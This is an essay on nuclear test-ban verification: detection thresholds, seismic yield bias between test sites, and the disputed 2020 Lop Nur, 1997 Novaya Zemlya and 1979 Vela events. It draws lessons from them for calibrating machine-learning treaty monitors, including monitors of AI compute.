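Because a state can muffle a violation, a monitor has two detection thresholds. One is the smallest violation it catches when nobody is hiding anything, and the other is the smallest it catches when the host state does its best to deceive it. Rival states care mainly about the second, which is larger. Developers of machine-learning models usually report performance on ordinary examples, which measures only the first.

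### How low is low enough

Technical Working Group 2 ended in dispute and returned its questions to the diplomats. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made both governments more eager for an agreement, but in early 1963 they still disagreed over whether three or seven inspections a year would be enough. So in July they settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which did not cover underground tests. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) describes the treaty as the Cold War rivals' first major formal agreement on arms.

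A generation later, the US Congress wanted to know how low a limit on underground tests it could safely accept. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) divided the problem into explosions above 10 kilotons, explosions between 10 kilotons and 1 or 2, explosions below 1 or 2 kilotons, and a complete ban. The office judged that networks could confidently detect and identify explosions smaller than 1 kiloton if nobody tried to hide them. The practical threshold was higher because the network also had to defeat any credible attempt at evasion. Smaller explosions are easier to hide, must be distinguished from many more earthquakes and mine blasts, and produce signals that depend more on local conditions.

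The office concluded that some detection threshold would always remain, even under a complete ban, and that science alone could not show whether it was acceptable. A government has to weigh the harm from violations it might miss against the treaty's benefits. Two people can therefore accept the same technical estimates but disagree about whether a treaty is verifiable, because they differ about how much nuclear weapons matter or how likely the rival is to cheat.

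The argument has since moved to smaller explosions. The National Academies' report found that tests under 100 tonnes could help with weapon safety and simple low-yield bombs, and that tests between 100 tonnes and 1 kiloton could help improve warhead designs. Schneider (2025), in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*, argues that the United States should resume testing. He cites a former director of Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, who warned in 1999 of "an intolerable disadvantage" if rivals tested just below what monitors could detect. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, also takes the possibility of secret tests seriously but argues against resuming American testing, because the United States has conducted 1,054 tests and China 45, so China would learn more from a general return to testing.

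### The event of 22 June 2020

In February 2026 the United States openly accused China of exploiting this blind spot. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and used decoupling to hide it, according to a *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*. Eleven days later another US official, Christopher Yeaw, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at Lop Nur, China's test site, about 720 kilometres away. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*.

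The station belongs to the International Monitoring System, but the CTBTO, which runs the network, did not support the accusation. It first announced that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published an interview in which an ambassador cited this as a rebuttal. On 17 February the CTBTO (2026) added that the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart. It said that the network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, that these events were far smaller, and that nobody could confidently assess their cause from its data alone.

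These statements are compatible, because a monitor that finds nothing consistent with a test rules out only tests big enough for it to recognise. The Chinese ambassador treated the first statement as evidence of innocence, but it could not rule out a muffled explosion of a few hundred tonnes. Washington also claimed more than the data supported. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a wave pattern that can be consistent with an explosion, but warned that natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially in data from a single good station. It said it could neither confirm nor refute Washington's claim. Commercial satellite pictures were also inconclusive, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*.

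The experts disagree on how many events there were. Yeaw described one explosion. SWP reads the double signal as an explosion followed by the collapse of the cavity, which would fit a muffled test. However, the two locations that the CTBTO published are nearly 60 kilometres apart. A cavity collapse cannot explain the second signal unless those locations are badly wrong, which is possible for such weak events.

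Estimates of the size of the Lop Nur event depend on a fitted line, as they did in 1959. SWP reports an American estimate of 10 tonnes if the explosion was not muffled, or 200 to 400 tonnes if muffling reduced the signal by a factor of 20 to 40. A NORSAR seismologist told NPR that the signal would correspond to perhaps tens of tonnes, or up to about a kiloton if the explosion was in a large cavity. For magnitude 2.75, the 1959 formulas give 126 tonnes on the American line and 7 tonnes on the Soviet one. Neither formula is suitable for Lop Nur, because scientists fitted them to much larger explosions in Nevada. But the factor of 19 between the results shows how far two reasonable fits can diverge for events much smaller than those in their data.

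More sensitive software may not settle the matter. Kitov searched the network's recordings from 21 to 23 June 2020 again, looking for signals that resembled those of known past events in the region. This method can find much weaker events than the routine software can, but it mostly added small events of uncertain origin. It produced 30 candidates in three days, where the official bulletin had one, which was too strong to be the alleged test. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6:00 and 15:00, which suggests mining and other industrial activity. Kitov does not identify any of them as a nuclear test, and analysts would still have to review them.

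The test-ban treaty provides for consultations and on-site inspections in such cases, but only once it enters into force. Floyd reminded the Geneva conference in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (2026) that its negotiators had never meant the network to work alone. American officials accuse China of refusing to let others place seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows them to its own site in Nevada, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Yeaw would not say whether Washington had evidence beyond the public seismic data.

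Since then the Americans have started collecting new data. The Straits Times (2026), in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*, reports that on 30 September the US nuclear weapons agency set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear explosions. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) adds that the explosion took place in a tunnel and mimicked a muffled test. The results should help American analysts but may not persuade Beijing, since the Soviet delegation dismissed Hardtack II as data the Americans had collected with their own instruments.

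### The cut-off on a classifier's score

A machine-learning monitor would add another number to argue about, the cut-off *t* that an event's score *s* has to reach to raise an alarm. The cut-off is a point on the model's own scale, while the detection threshold is an amount of the forbidden thing, such as kilotons. Negotiators can connect them by asking how large an explosion must be before the classifier catches it, say, nine times in ten:

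*Y*<sub>90</sub>(*t*) = the smallest yield *Y* for which P(*s* ≥ *t*, given an explosion of yield *Y*) is at least 0.9

Raising *t* raises *Y*<sub>90</sub>, so whoever controls the cut-off also controls the treaty's real threshold, whatever the text of the treaty promises.

In his search, for example, Kitov set the cut-off at each station so that the software would pick up one signal a minute on average, then kept only groups of signals that could have come from the same event. He chose that rate to suit his method, but in a treaty it would help determine how many unexplained events each country had to answer for.

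Working out *Y*<sub>90</sub> requires recordings of known explosions of many sizes, including muffled ones. Very few exist for small muffled nuclear tests, so the developers would have to simulate them or extrapolate from larger ones. The experts of 1958 had the same difficulty with Rainier.

Retraining a model can also change its scores, so a score of 0.8 may not correspond to the same yield from one year to the next. Writing the cut-off *t* into a treaty would therefore be a mistake. The governments could instead agree on the yield that the monitor has to detect, how reliably it must do so, on which test cases and against which methods of concealment. Technicians could then reset *t* whenever the model changed. The governments would still have to agree on the test cases, and a rival as persistent as Riznichenko would find many objections to them.

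Governments would also have to decide what equal treatment means, because using the same cut-off for every country would still leave some monitored more closely than others. Past recordings from a known test site may help the network detect new explosions there of a few tonnes or even less, according to a report that Liang cites, while the general limit elsewhere is about 500 tonnes. A state that accepts nearby stations would also be monitored more closely than one that refuses them. Setting a different cut-off for each region could even out the detection thresholds, but only by making the monitor less sensitive where it works best or more prone to false alarms where it works badly. The more closely monitored state would probably ask for lower sensitivity on its own territory, and its rival would resist.

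Neither state can safely let the other set the detection threshold. An inspecting state could lower it until ordinary mining looked suspicious, and a host state could raise it until almost nothing did. A neutral agency could set it under rules both states had approved, provided that both trusted the agency. Another option is to publish the scores and let each government apply its own threshold, which is roughly what happened with the 2020 event. Washington considered the signal a probable explosion, while the test-ban organisation found it too weak to judge. Separate thresholds can work as long as an alarm has no automatic consequence. If an alarm triggers an inspection, the governments have to agree on a single threshold in advance.

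## Calibrating a monitor on the other side's territory

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limited underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Neither country ratified it for 16 years, but both said they had obeyed it since 1976. Seismologists all over the world could easily tell when and where the large tests took place, but in the 1970s Washington and Moscow began to quarrel over how powerful they were. American analysts estimated the power of Soviet tests with a formula they had fitted to explosions in Nevada and the Sahara.

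When developers train a machine-learning monitor in one country and use it in another, the same measurement can mean different things in the two places, and the model's output does not show the difference.

The 150-kiloton limit seems to have come from negotiation rather than from what seismologists could measure. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), Nixon offered 100 kilotons in Moscow, and Henry Kissinger raised the figure to 150 after hearing that the US defence secretary insisted on it. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who worked on the treaty, gives a different account in a 2007 memoir for the PIR Center, a Russian think tank. One of Kissinger's former deputies told him that the two sides had first agreed on 200 kilotons and that Nixon then talked Brezhnev down to 150.

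### A formula fitted in Nevada

The Office of Technology Assessment uses the same kind of straight line between magnitude *M* and yield *Y* that scientists had argued over in 1959, with one term added:

*M* = *A* + *B* log<sub>10</sub> *Y* + bias correction

The bias correction allows for differences between test sites. The US government kept its values of the constants *A* and *B* secret, but Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, published a version for large explosions in Nevada:

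log<sub>10</sub> *Y* = 1.25 *m*<sub>b</sub> − 4.95

The magnitude *m*<sub>b</sub> is measured from P waves, the fast waves that travel through the Earth's body. Solving the formula for *m*<sub>b</sub> gives *m*<sub>b</sub> = 3.96 + 0.8 log<sub>10</sub> *Y*, so the slope *B* is 0.8. Sykes (1991) found almost the same slope, 0.79, using explosions from several countries in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*.

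The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, stands on old, cold rock that transmits the waves well. The same explosion therefore produces a larger magnitude there. The Office of Technology Assessment reports a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units and uses 0.35 in its own calculations. For a test exactly at the treaty limit:

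1. In Nevada, 150 kilotons gives a magnitude of 3.96 + 0.8 × 2.18 = 5.70.
2. In Kazakhstan, the same explosion gives 5.70 + 0.35 = 6.05.
3. An analyst who puts 6.05 into the Nevada formula gets log<sub>10</sub> *Y* = 2.61, or about 410 kilotons.

In general, the estimate is too large by a factor of 10<sup>bias/*B*</sup>, which here is 10<sup>0.35/0.8</sup> ≈ 2.7, so a legal Soviet test would look like a flagrant violation.

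American officials had already seen this happen on their own territory. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island that also sits on colder rock, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

### Cold rock or cheating

As soon as the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began to report Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately and Moscow denied the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed that the formula needed a bias correction, but adopted only about half the value the data suggested. Van der Vink and Paine attribute this to caution, since a small correction made analysts unlikely to underestimate a Soviet test. It also made them likely to accuse the Soviet Union of violations it had not committed.

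Evernden and Marsh put the official correction at 0.2 and say the government set it "by bureaucratic fiat". Conservative critics also thought politics had shaped the figure, but in the opposite direction. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) accuses the Carter White House of ordering a new method that roughly halved the estimates, so that Soviet tests would appear legal. A correction of 0.2 lowers the estimates by a factor of 1.8.

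The size of the correction mattered enormously. The largest Soviet tests in Kazakhstan after 1976 had a magnitude of about 6.2, and the published Nevada formula turns that into very different yields:

| Bias correction | Who used or proposed it | Estimated yield at magnitude 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | US analysts before 1977 | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2 | US government from 1977 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | Office of Technology Assessment | 230 kilotons |
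| 0.45 | Evernden and Marsh | 173 kilotons |

A bias correction is only meaningful together with the magnitude-yield line it corrects, so the third row alone doesn't show that the Soviet Union was guilty. Sykes compared hard rock with hard rock, whereas most American tests took place in softer rock that produces weaker signals. With a bias of 0.35 and his own line, magnitude 6.2 comes out at about 150 kilotons. Scientists who quoted different biases could therefore agree about the yield, which was probably hard for senators to follow.

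The Reagan administration formally accused the Soviet Union of a "likely violation". In 1988, Congress asked the director of the US arms control agency to explain this finding. He answered that Washington called violations likely because it could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. This reasoning treats the monitor's uncertainty as evidence against the country it is monitoring.

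The Heritage Foundation had a better argument. Tests at the same site share the same bias, so analysts can compare them with each other without knowing the bias. From 1978, Soviet tests in Kazakhstan were about twice as powerful as before. If the later tests were at the limit, the earlier ones had been at less than half of it for almost three years, and Heritage could not believe that Moscow would hold back for that long.

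The increase was real, but it doesn't show that the later tests were too large. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that the Soviet Union had tested in a similar pattern before the treaty and may have moved its bigger tests from the Arctic to Kazakhstan. It also notes that a government that had cheated would be unlikely to offer to let its rival calibrate the site, since the rival could apply the better calibration to recordings of old tests. Sykes later found no Soviet tests above 120 kilotons in Kazakhstan between July 1973 and June 1979, so the Soviet Union does seem to have held back, for whatever reason.

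Seismologists could check the bias with surface waves, which travel along the outside of the Earth and mostly avoid the hot rock under Nevada, so one formula works for hard rock almost anywhere. For 33 Soviet explosions, Evernden and Marsh found that uncorrected P waves gave yields three to four times larger than surface waves did. Sykes and Cifuentes used surface waves to recalibrate the P-wave formula in *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* (1984). Their estimates for the seven largest Soviet tests up to 1982 were nearly identical and close to 150 kilotons. However, an explosion can release old stresses in the rock, which distorts the surface waves, and Sykes found yield estimates from surface waves less precise.

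Evernden and Marsh also argued from weapons design. Without a correction, the early Soviet programme seems to have had no tests of 10 to 14 kilotons, the range in which Americans tested the first stage of their hydrogen bombs. With a large correction, the Soviet pattern looks like the American one. I find this less convincing than the seismology because it assumes that Soviet designers worked like American ones, which repeats the original mistake of applying one country's pattern to another.

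The government could also have run its monitor on its own tests. Depending on the method, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 measured above the 150-kiloton limit. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many measured above it. Any measurement has some scatter, so if a country tests right at the limit, about half of its tests will seem to exceed it.

Timerbaev's PIR Center memoir lists 13 American enquiries about oversized Soviet tests between 1976 and 1985, and eight Soviet enquiries about American ones. He says both sides made these enquiries quietly, and he attributes many of them to differences in geology.

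### Measuring beside the bomb

The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet tests at the test site, with a system called CORRTEX. It works as follows:

1. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb, and lower an electrical cable into it.
2. The bomb's shock wave crushes the cable and short-circuits it, at a point that moves up the cable as the wave expands.
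3. Equipment on the surface records the position of the short circuit at fixed intervals, which gives the speed of the shock wave.
4. Analysts fit a curve to these readings. In the same rock, a faster wave means a larger explosion.

Washington said that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons, compared with a factor of two for seismic methods. A factor of two means that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that seismologists could do as well as CORRTEX if they combined several kinds of wave and calibrated the Soviet site. If each of *n* independent methods has an uncertainty factor *K*, the combined factor is

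*F* = *K*<sup>1/√*n*</sup>

Combining three methods, each uncertain by a factor of two, reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5. Combining methods reduces only random errors, so an error that comes from the site itself remains until someone calibrates the site.

CORRTEX also had the calibration problem. Its analysts used a curve drawn from American tests, and its claimed accuracy was based on four trials in Nevada. They also had to decide which few milliseconds of data to use. Van der Vink and Paine report that for one American test of 62 kilotons, one window gave an average estimate of 110 kilotons and a slightly narrower one gave 60. Analysts knew which to prefer because they had tested in that kind of rock before.

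The system was also useless for finding secret tests, because the host had to announce the explosion and let foreigners drill beside it. Van der Vink and Paine, who favoured a complete test ban, suspect this was part of its appeal to officials who opposed a ban. They quote a Pentagon official who wrote much the same after leaving the government.

### What the joint shots settled

In 1987 weapons scientists from both countries met in Geneva to help the diplomats, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The two governments agreed to try the rival methods on real explosions, one at each test site. A White House statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988) describes the purpose as to make it easier to agree on verification, so that the treaty could finally be ratified.

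The Nevada explosion took place in August 1988 and the Soviet one in September. At the Soviet site, American instruments beside the bomb measured 115 kilotons and Soviet ones 122, according to press reports that Sykes cites. The estimates from distant seismic stations were consistent with both figures.

The Nevada explosion was more awkward because the American system, CORRTEX, gave readings of about 155 and 163 kilotons, which apparently put the United States in breach of the treaty. The Soviet news agency reported that Soviet seismometers, which American officials had dismissed as unreliable, gave 140, which was within the limit. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet side of the experiment, later claimed that the true figure was 180. American officials insisted that the test was below the limit. The readings of 140 and 163 differ by a factor of only 1.16, so both could easily be honest measurements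 of the same explosion.

The experiment showed that each side could work at the other's most secret site, and it let American analysts measure a Soviet explosion themselves. By 1990 on-site measurements and better methods had lowered American estimates of past Soviet yields. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) ruled out any major violation. The committee could not tell whether the Soviets had complied fully or committed a few slight violations, for which it saw no clear military reason. Sykes similarly estimated five tests after 1976 at 157 to 170 kilotons, all consistent with the limit, but his method couldn't exclude an excess of ten per cent or less.

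One explosion could not calibrate the whole Soviet site, let alone the country. Sykes had to divide the Shagan River area, where the largest Kazakh tests took place, into three parts, because P-wave magnitudes were 0.145 lower in the northeast than in the southwest for the same yield. An analyst who calibrated in the southwest would estimate a 150-kiloton test in the northeast at 98 kilotons. A host could exploit such a difference if its rival did not know about it. The joint experiment also left the Soviet Arctic site uncalibrated.

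George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed new verification rules in June 1990. The rules allowed inspections of tests above 35 kilotons and measurements beside the bomb for tests above 50. A state that wanted to cheat would now have to make a large test look smaller than 35 kilotons, rather than 150. The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September, and it entered into force on 11 December 1990.

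### The same mistake in a trained model

A monitor learns how measurements *x* relate to the truth *y* in places where its developers know the truth. It will work elsewhere only if P(*x* | *y*), the chance of each measurement given the truth, is about the same there. It was not the same in Kazakhstan, where an explosion of a given yield produced a larger magnitude than in Nevada. Testing the yield formula on more Nevada explosions would never have revealed this difference.

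Suppose that a monitor raises an alarm whenever it estimates a yield above 150 kilotons. With the slope of 0.8, the bias of 0.35 and random scatter of a factor of two, the chance of an alarm is:

| True yield | Formula used where it was fitted | Nevada formula used in Kazakhstan | Kazakhstan formula used in Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kilotons | 0.1% | 40% | Under 0.1% |
| 100 kilotons | 13% | 96% | Under 0.1% |
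| 300 kilotons | 97.5% | Over 99.9% | 19% |

The same bias makes one side's monitor flag compliant activity and the other side's miss most violations at twice the limit. Two states that exchanged their home-trained models could end up with very unequal monitoring, even if both models performed equally well at home.

The yield formula was unusually easy to correct. Geologists could explain the error, and subtracting one constant removed most of it. A neural network has no such constant to adjust, and it may have learned hundreds of local details, such as the way nearby rock scatters waves or the usual timing of blasts at local mines. A classifier's good score on recordings from the US Pacific Northwest is therefore little evidence of how it would perform at Lop Nur.

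A model trained on pictures of American bombers on desert airfields might also do badly with Russian bombers on snow. A model trained to recognise large AI training runs from the power use of American data centres might raise false alarms at Chinese data centres with different chips, cooling and work schedules, or miss a run that it would have caught in Virginia.

Averaging several models, like combining seismic methods, would reduce only the errors that the models don't share. Models trained on the same country's data would probably share the important errors. Developers could instead favour measurements that vary less between countries, as seismologists did with surface waves, though this might reduce precision.

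Before accepting a monitor, negotiators should ask what happens when its developers leave a whole country out of the training data and then test on that country:

loss = error rate in the omitted country − error rate in the countries used for training

They need this figure separately for false alarms and missed detections, since a rise in one can hide a fall in the other. Splitting the data randomly doesn't measure it, because recordings from every country end up on both sides of the split. If American analysts had left Alaska out and then tested on it, they would have seen the problem in 1965 from the 80-kiloton explosion.

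### Labels that both sides accept

The best remedy is to train the monitor on examples from both countries. The 1974 treaty provided for this on a small scale. Each side was to give the other the yields of two past tests from every geologically distinct part of its test sites. Two explosions are the minimum needed to fit a straight line, and the treaty called for yields as close to 150 kilotons as possible, where accuracy mattered most. But the exchange could not happen until the treaty was ratified, and American senators would not ratify it, partly because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields. The two sides exchanged the data in June 1988.

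The Heritage Foundation objected that Moscow could lie about the yields. If it declared two 300-kiloton tests as 150 kilotons each, American analysts would halve their estimates of every later test. Machine-learning researchers call this data poisoning, and it is a serious worry for any shared training set. Radiochemical analysis of a test's debris gives the yield to within about ten per cent, but the testing state controls the debris.

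Sykes found a good way to check labels supplied by the host. In 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of many old tests. Sykes fitted his formula to explosions elsewhere, without using the Soviet yields, and adjusted for the difference in rock. His results agreed closely with the Soviet figures for the largest explosions. Inspectors could check a shared training set the same way, by building a model without the host's labels and looking for labels that differ from its predictions. This works only if they understand the differences between the countries well enough to correct for them first.

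The two states could also create examples whose correct labels both know. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union could exchange nuclear devices of known yield and explode them at each other's sites, or measure the yield of the host's own tests with CORRTEX. Chemical explosions are much easier to arrange, and Soviet scientists set some off near the Kazakh site for a private American group that was recording there. For satellite monitoring, the host could park a known aircraft in the open during a pass. In a data centre, it could run an agreed AI workload while the monitor records. The inspecting state should choose the time and place, because otherwise the host could stage every example where the monitor works best.

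States could also keep a sealed test set. Each would contribute labelled cases that the developers never see, and a joint commission would score the finished model on each country's cases separately. If a monitor raises no false alarms on *n* innocent cases, the states can be 95 per cent confident that its false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 innocent cases, and they must resemble the cases the monitor will be used on. To show with the same confidence that it catches at least nine violations in ten, the commission would need to test it on 29 known violations and find no misses.

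Innocent cases are plentiful, but no government will supply 29 real violations from its own territory. Developers would have to simulate them or borrow examples from other countries, which brings back the original problem. The best substitute is probably a staged violation, such as a muffled chemical explosion or a test workload that both sides agree to treat as forbidden. Each side would suspect the other of staging the violations that are easiest to catch, so each should design the violations staged on the other's territory.

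Before the model raises its first alarm, the states also need to decide how they will correct it. After 1976 the correction was bound to look political, because anyone who increased it was also clearing the Soviet Union of a charge. A rule agreed beforehand, with a fixed schedule and fixed tests, would be easier to defend. The 1990 treaty rules let a joint US-Soviet commission change some technical provisions, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wanted the Senate to approve any change to those essential for monitoring. If senators took the same view of a trained model, every recalibration could need a two-thirds vote.

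## False alarms and what happens after one

Suppose a network records 10,000 natural events in a year when one country carries out a single hidden nuclear test. A monitor catches 95 per cent of tests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of natural events. It would raise about 100 false alarms that year and at most one real one, so less than 1 per cent of its alarms would be real.

The general rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is

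P(test | alarm) = *dT* / (*dT* + *fN*)

where *T* is the number of tests a year, *N* the number of natural events, *d* the share of tests that the monitor catches and *f* the share of natural events that it wrongly flags. Raising *d* to 100 per cent would barely help, because the 100 false alarms would remain. If *f* falls to 1 in 100,000, the monitor raises about one false alarm a decade, and roughly 90 per cent of its alarms are real.

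A real network has to sort more events than this. Analysts in Vienna record about 130 a day, so a monitor that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them would raise nearly 500 false alarms a year. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, testers would need to run the monitor on about 300,000 innocent events without a single false alarm. The Vienna analysts take more than six years to record that many events.

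The result also depends on how often the country cheats, and that is what rival governments disagree about:

| Hidden tests the government expects | Alarms that are real, if the monitor flags 1% of natural events | Alarms that are real, if it flags 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | 0.9% | 90% |
| One a decade | 0.1% | 49% |
| One a century | 0.01% | 9% |

Two governments can look at the same alarm from the same excellent monitor and reasonably put the chance of a violation at 90 per cent and 9 per cent, because they started with different views of how likely the country was to commit one.

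### What an error costs each side

A government should act on an alarm when the expected harm from ignoring it exceeds the expected harm from a false accusation. If *M* is the cost of missing a violation and *F* the cost of a false accusation, it should act when

P(violation | alarm) > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

An inspecting state that thinks a missed test is 99 times as bad as a false accusation should act on any alarm with more than a 1 per cent chance of being real. Even alarms from the monitor with 100 false alarms a year almost reach that threshold. A state that considers the two errors equally bad should act only when the chance is above 50 per cent.

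The host state gains little from a sensitive monitor on its own territory, since it already knows whether it is cheating. A false alarm may bring a public accusation or a demand to visit places the host has good military reasons to hide, or give a rival an excuse to leave the agreement. False alarms also hurt the inspecting state, though less obviously. Its analysts waste time on them, and other governments become less willing to believe its next accusation.

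The burden of a false alarm, *F*, depends on what happens after it. If an analyst only has to recheck the recordings, *F* is perhaps an hour's work, and 100 false alarms a year are manageable. *F* is much larger if the alarm leads to a formal accusation, as in August 1997, when the United States accused Russia of a nuclear test four days after an earthquake.

### An earthquake under the Kara Sea

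In August 1997, American satellites photographed technicians lowering equipment into the ground on Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic, where the Soviet Union had held its last nuclear test in 1990. Russia had signed the test-ban treaty in 1996. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997) quotes an intelligence analyst who called the activity on 14 and 16 August "a dead ringer" for past tests. The US Air Force sent a plane with radiation detectors downwind of the site on the 14th, but it found nothing.

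Early on 16 August, seismic stations recorded an event of magnitude 3.5 in the region. A prototype of the test-ban data centre, then in Virginia, received the signals automatically. About an hour later its software placed the event at sea, roughly 100 kilometres from Novaya Zemlya, which was essentially correct.

The CIA's analysts received the data on 18 August and were alarmed. Some of the signals looked like those of past tests, and the event had happened close to the hour, as Russian tests usually did. A committee of about ten specialists threw out the recordings from Russia and Sweden because it considered those sensors badly calibrated. It concluded from the remaining stations that the event was probably at sea but could have been at the test site. The alert to policymakers left out this doubt and mistakenly gave the coordinates of an old nuclear test.

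Excluding stations did much of the damage. Seismologists can estimate how far away an event was from the gap between its fast P waves and its slower S waves, much as people time thunder after lightning:

distance ≈ 8 km × (seconds between the P and S waves)

One of the stations the Americans used, in southern Finland, is almost exactly as far from the earthquake as from the test site, so the gap there looked the same as it had for the 1990 test (van der Vink, Park and colleagues, *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty*, 1998). At Kevo, a station in northern Finland that the analysts had not used, the gap was about eight seconds longer than in 1990. The rule of thumb puts the event more than 60 kilometres further from Kevo than the 1990 test, and the more careful calculation in *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* puts it at least 80 kilometres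 further.

In a commentary in *Nature*, Richards and Kim (1997) give other evidence that the event was an earthquake. The sea there was about 400 metres deep, so a secret test would have needed a huge drilling operation. The S waves were strong compared with the P waves, which is typical of earthquakes because they slide rock sideways along a fault, whereas an explosion mainly pushes outwards. A small aftershock followed about four hours later. The recordings also resembled those of an earthquake in the same sea in 1986.

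Washington had protested to Moscow on 20 August, before most of this analysis existed. Officials took until November to withdraw the charge:

| Date in 1997 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 August | Norwegian scientists told the Pentagon that the event was offshore |
| 28 August | The Washington Times reported the suspicion, and Russia's atomic energy minister said it was an ordinary earthquake |
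| Early September | The CIA-led committee accepted that the event was at sea and unrelated to the activity at the test site |
| 11 September | British scientists told the Pentagon that it resembled the 1986 earthquake |
| 20 October | The Washington Post quoted a White House official who still thought an explosion more likely than not |
| 4 November | The CIA announced that the event was almost certainly not nuclear |

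The government took 80 days to drop the accusation, although the software had found the location in an hour. Meanwhile, Russia demanded an apology, according to RFE/RL. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Nuclear Test on Novaya Zemlya* reports that a Russian spokesman suggested the accusation was connected to the US Senate's coming debate on the treaty. President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate on 23 September, while officials were still calling the event unresolved. Two days later the director of the prototype data centre was due to present the centre's analysis to a scientific meeting, but the Pentagon withdrew permission.

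Even the CIA's final statement (1997) was grudging. It reported that four outside experts had reviewed the case and concluded that nobody could say with certainty whether the event was an earthquake or an explosion. The CIA drew the lesson that very small tests are hard to identify. The Arms Control Association's *Testing the CTB Regime* draws nearly the opposite lesson, because an unfinished network had located and identified an event equivalent to about 100 tons of TNT, a tenth of the network's advertised threshold. The seismic evidence supports the Arms Control Association. In the CIA's defence, policymakers expected a fast answer, and Richards and Kim concede that governments may have to decide quickly even when the best data arrive days or weeks later.

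The analysts also gave too much weight to the activity at the test site. Both countries were conducting permitted experiments that use ordinary explosives on nuclear material without starting a chain reaction. Van der Vink and colleagues note that the preparations look almost identical to those for a real test, so observers can infer little from them about which one is coming. It is also not rare for earthquakes to coincide with such activity. On the day of the second American experiment of this kind, seismologists recorded four earthquakes at the Nevada test site, and a suspicious Russian analyst could have built a similar case against the United States. Arms control groups had suggested inviting foreign observers to the Nevada experiments, but the US government refused.

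Governments often promise that a person will review a machine's findings before they accuse another state. In 1997 the machine located the event correctly, but people discarded some of the evidence and overruled it. Human review still helps, but only if someone else can see which data the reviewer left out.

### A flash that nobody could settle

Some alarms never get an agreed explanation. On 22 September 1979 an ageing American Vela satellite, designed to spot nuclear tests, recorded a double flash of light over the South Atlantic or southern Indian Ocean. An atmospheric nuclear explosion produces such a flash because its fireball is first transparent, then opaque, then transparent again as it expands. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) describes a CIA-sponsored panel that found the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion. In 1980 a White House panel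 decided the flash was probably not nuclear.

The White House panel relied partly on base rates. Vela satellites had recorded about a hundred unexplained signals, which analysts called the "zoo", and the panel thought this was another, perhaps sunlight reflecting off debris from a collision with a tiny meteoroid. The satellite's two light sensors had also disagreed more than expected during the second part of the flash. Wright and De Geer reply in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* that the sensors also diverged during a confirmed French test, though later in the flash, and that most debris from a collision would have flown out of view. The zoo argument depends on how closely the new signal resembled the old ones, and even the panel accepted that the first part of the flash closely matched known tests.

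Politics made the question harder to settle. The main suspects were Israel and South Africa, and Burr and Cohen point out that an Israeli test would have endangered the peace treaty President Carter brokered between Egypt and Israel six months earlier. They think the flash was a test. A member of the White House panel said in 2019 that the chance was "as close to zero as it gets", according to *The Vela Incident*, an article on Space.com. No other satellite detected the flash, and the government kept most of the data secret for decades. In 1997, by contrast, outsiders could correct Washington because they had their own recordings.

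### Deterring a cheater who has to stay hidden

Alarms are useful partly because a state that fears them may not cheat. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, takes this argument from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. They describe a "covert adversary", which wants to cheat but also wants nobody to find out. Such an adversary holds back when

*p* × *C* > *G*

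where *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost of exposure and *G* the gain from cheating.

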